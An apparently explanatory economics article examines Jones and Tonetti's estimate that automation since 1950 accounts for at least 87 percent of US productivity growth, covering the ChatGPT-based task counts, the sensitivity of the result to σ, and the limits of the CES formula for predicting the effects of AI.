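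The instructions may also bias the list towards tasks that machines have since taken over. The published example, for the motor vehicle industry, instructs the model not to neglect work that is now fully mechanised, such as exterior painting. That makes sense for a complete history, but too many such tasks would exaggerate how much automation has happened since 1950. The example also has the model consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture instructions.

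In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors but not a consistent bias in the model. Having historians rate a sample of the same tasks, without seeing the model's answers, would be a better check.

A fairly small bias would matter. If machines did 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, the automation rate since 1950 would be half as high. The gap between those percentages is about 25 tasks on a list of 150.

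### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same accounting to estimate that US private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth if automation had stopped in 1950. They assume that machines, people and general productivity would still have improved at their historical rates, but that machines would not have spread to new tasks.

In the frozen economy, machines' work becomes so cheap as they improve that capital's share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent. That share measures how much the economy gains from further improvement, so machines could keep improving at the same speed and add almost nothing to output. Productivity growth is about 1.0 percentage point a year lower than it actually was. Between 1950 and 2023, productivity would have risen by no more than about 12 percent, compared with an actual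 rise of about 2.4-fold.

The losses are smaller in the individual industries. If automation had stopped in 1987, the computer industry would have lost 20 percent of its productivity growth, retail and software 50 percent each, and motor vehicles 57 percent. One reason is that these experiments cover 30 years instead of 73, so the losses have less time to build up. In agriculture, where the experiment also stops automation in 1950, the loss is only 28 percent, partly because capital receives a much larger share of income there.

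The experiment describes past growth and doesn't predict what people would have done without further automation. If inventors had been unable to automate new tasks, they would probably have worked harder on helping people do those tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would have shifted, but hold it fixed to keep the calculation simple. The true loss could therefore be smaller than 87 percent, even though that figure is a minimum under their assumptions.

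The 87 percent figure for automation's share of growth depends on what counts as automation. If automation means only the moment when a firm switches from a person to a machine, it contributes nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model. They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies, which is very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year and a great deal if everything Apple ever did counts. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half, which is closer to the industry results.

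### How robust is the 87 percent?

Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation with other values of σ and with half the measured automation rate. The table shows the results for private business. The last entry is calculated from their other figures because they leave it blank.

| Case | People and general productivity, per year (at most) | Machines' lead over people, per year (at least) | Productivity growth lost (at least) |
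|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | Under 5% |

The loss rises with σ, even though human tasks hold output back less when σ is higher. A higher σ also makes each newly automated task more valuable, so the same rate of automation accounts for more of past growth and people's contribution accounts for less.

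At σ = 0.5, the loss is larger than all the growth between 1950 and 2023, so without new automation productivity would have fallen by about a quarter. People and general productivity together would have worsened by 0.9 percent a year, which is hard to believe for a period when management and health improved. General productivity can fall if capital and workers end up in the wrong firms, but the decline would have had to last seven decades.

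By a rough calculation, if people and general productivity did not get worse overall, an automation rate of 1.7 percent requires a σ of about 0.26 or less, while half that rate allows a σ as high as about 0.6. The growth data therefore support a low σ only if the language model's count is roughly right.

With half the automation rate and σ at 0.3, the data would be compatible with an economy in which people improved about as fast as machines and automation contributed little. The data wouldn't prove this, because 0.1 points is only the minimum lead machines could have. Halving the automation rate weakens the result less at σ = 0.5. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 slides) reports that at least 45 percent of growth would still be lost in that case.

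Another study suggests that a small lead is possible. In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu estimated the automated share and machine productivity from industry data, without asking a language model. They found, according to Jones and Tonetti, that the average productivity of machines at their tasks in manufacturing had grown little since 1960. But they assumed that people never get better at a task and that general productivity doesn't change, so the two studies can't be compared directly. An estimate that combined Jones and Tonetti's flexible model with a separate count of automated tasks would be more informative than either study.

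### Where does σ = 0.3 come from?

Jones and Tonetti choose a value for σ rather than estimating it, drawing on studies of a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

| Study, as Jones and Tonetti report it | Elasticity between capital and labour |
|---|---|
| Gechert and others (2022), a meta-analysis of earlier estimates | 0.3 on average |
| Young (2025) | About 0.4 to 0.5 |
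| Oberfield and Raval (2021) | 0.5 to 0.7 |

They treat these figures as upper bounds on σ because studies of capital and labour also pick up the human tasks that firms hand over to machines. σ measures only how much firms shift towards tasks that machines already do when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. For example, if wages rise by 10 percent and the cost of machines stays the same, firms can make a little more use of longer standard contracts that need less negotiation.

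Such studies overstate σ more the longer firms have to adjust. Within a few months, a firm can automate little more than it already has, so a study would find an elasticity close to σ. Over decades, the difference can be large. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ is 0.3, but when the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, capital's share of income settles at a constant level, however many machines the economy adds. A researcher looking only at capital and labour would therefore conclude that the elasticity between them was one.

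The upper bound therefore rules out high values of σ but does little to identify the right one. σ could be anything below about 0.7 if Oberfield and Raval are right, and should be below 0.3 if the meta-analysis is right. Jones and Tonetti lowered their value from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 0.2 in July. Unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, but by only 11 percent if σ is 0.2.

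Direct evidence about tasks comes mostly from examples. In his May slides, Jones cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to their many other tasks, which become more valuable when software reads the scans. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, whose tasks AI could take over completely. The radiology example is consistent with a low σ, but growing demand for scans or slow adoption of the software could produce the same result. Nor can σ for a whole economy be inferred from one occupation.

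### From small price changes to a thousandfold increase

Even a perfect estimate of today's σ might be a poor guide to an economy with far more machine work. Researchers estimate elasticities from the usually modest price and wage differences they can observe, but the CES formula keeps σ constant even if machines produce a thousand times as much.

A slightly different formula combines 95 percent of the output from a two-task CES formula with a σ of 0.5 and 5 percent of the simple average of the two inputs. It might describe a law office where a few clients are happy with a good draft and no negotiation. With one unit of each task, its elasticity is 0.53 instead of the CES formula's 0.50, a difference far too small for the studies above to detect.

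| Units of the first task | Output, CES with σ = 0.5 | Output, with 5% from the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 26.9 |

The two formulas give similar results for any change that economists are likely to observe. But at a thousand units, one gives 13 times as much output as the other, and only the CES formula has a ceiling. The ceiling disappears if machine work can replace human work in even a small part of the economy, and that part could easily go undetected in present-day data.

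The estimated ceiling could also be too high. People might run out of uses for more machine work sooner than the CES formula implies, as they do with food. If the law office had only enough clients for 1.5 deals a day, small changes in drafting wouldn't reveal that limit either.

The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* raises a similar doubt about the whole model. The model's parameters describe the past several decades, and AI may change some that economists treat as fixed. It could change σ, for example, by leading firms to reorganise. When drafting costs almost nothing, a law firm might redesign its deals to need less negotiation, which no firm had reason to do when drafts were expensive.

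AI may soon provide better evidence, because the price of some machine work is falling much faster than the prices in older studies did. Researchers could track total spending on a fixed set of tasks that AI already does without human help. If the price of those tasks fell tenfold and nothing else changed, the CES formula predicts that spending on them would fall by about 80 percent at σ = 0.3, 68 percent at σ = 0.5 and 21 percent at σ = 0.9. The set has to stay fixed because spending on new AI tasks would hide the fall, just as new uses of computers make their income share hard to interpret.
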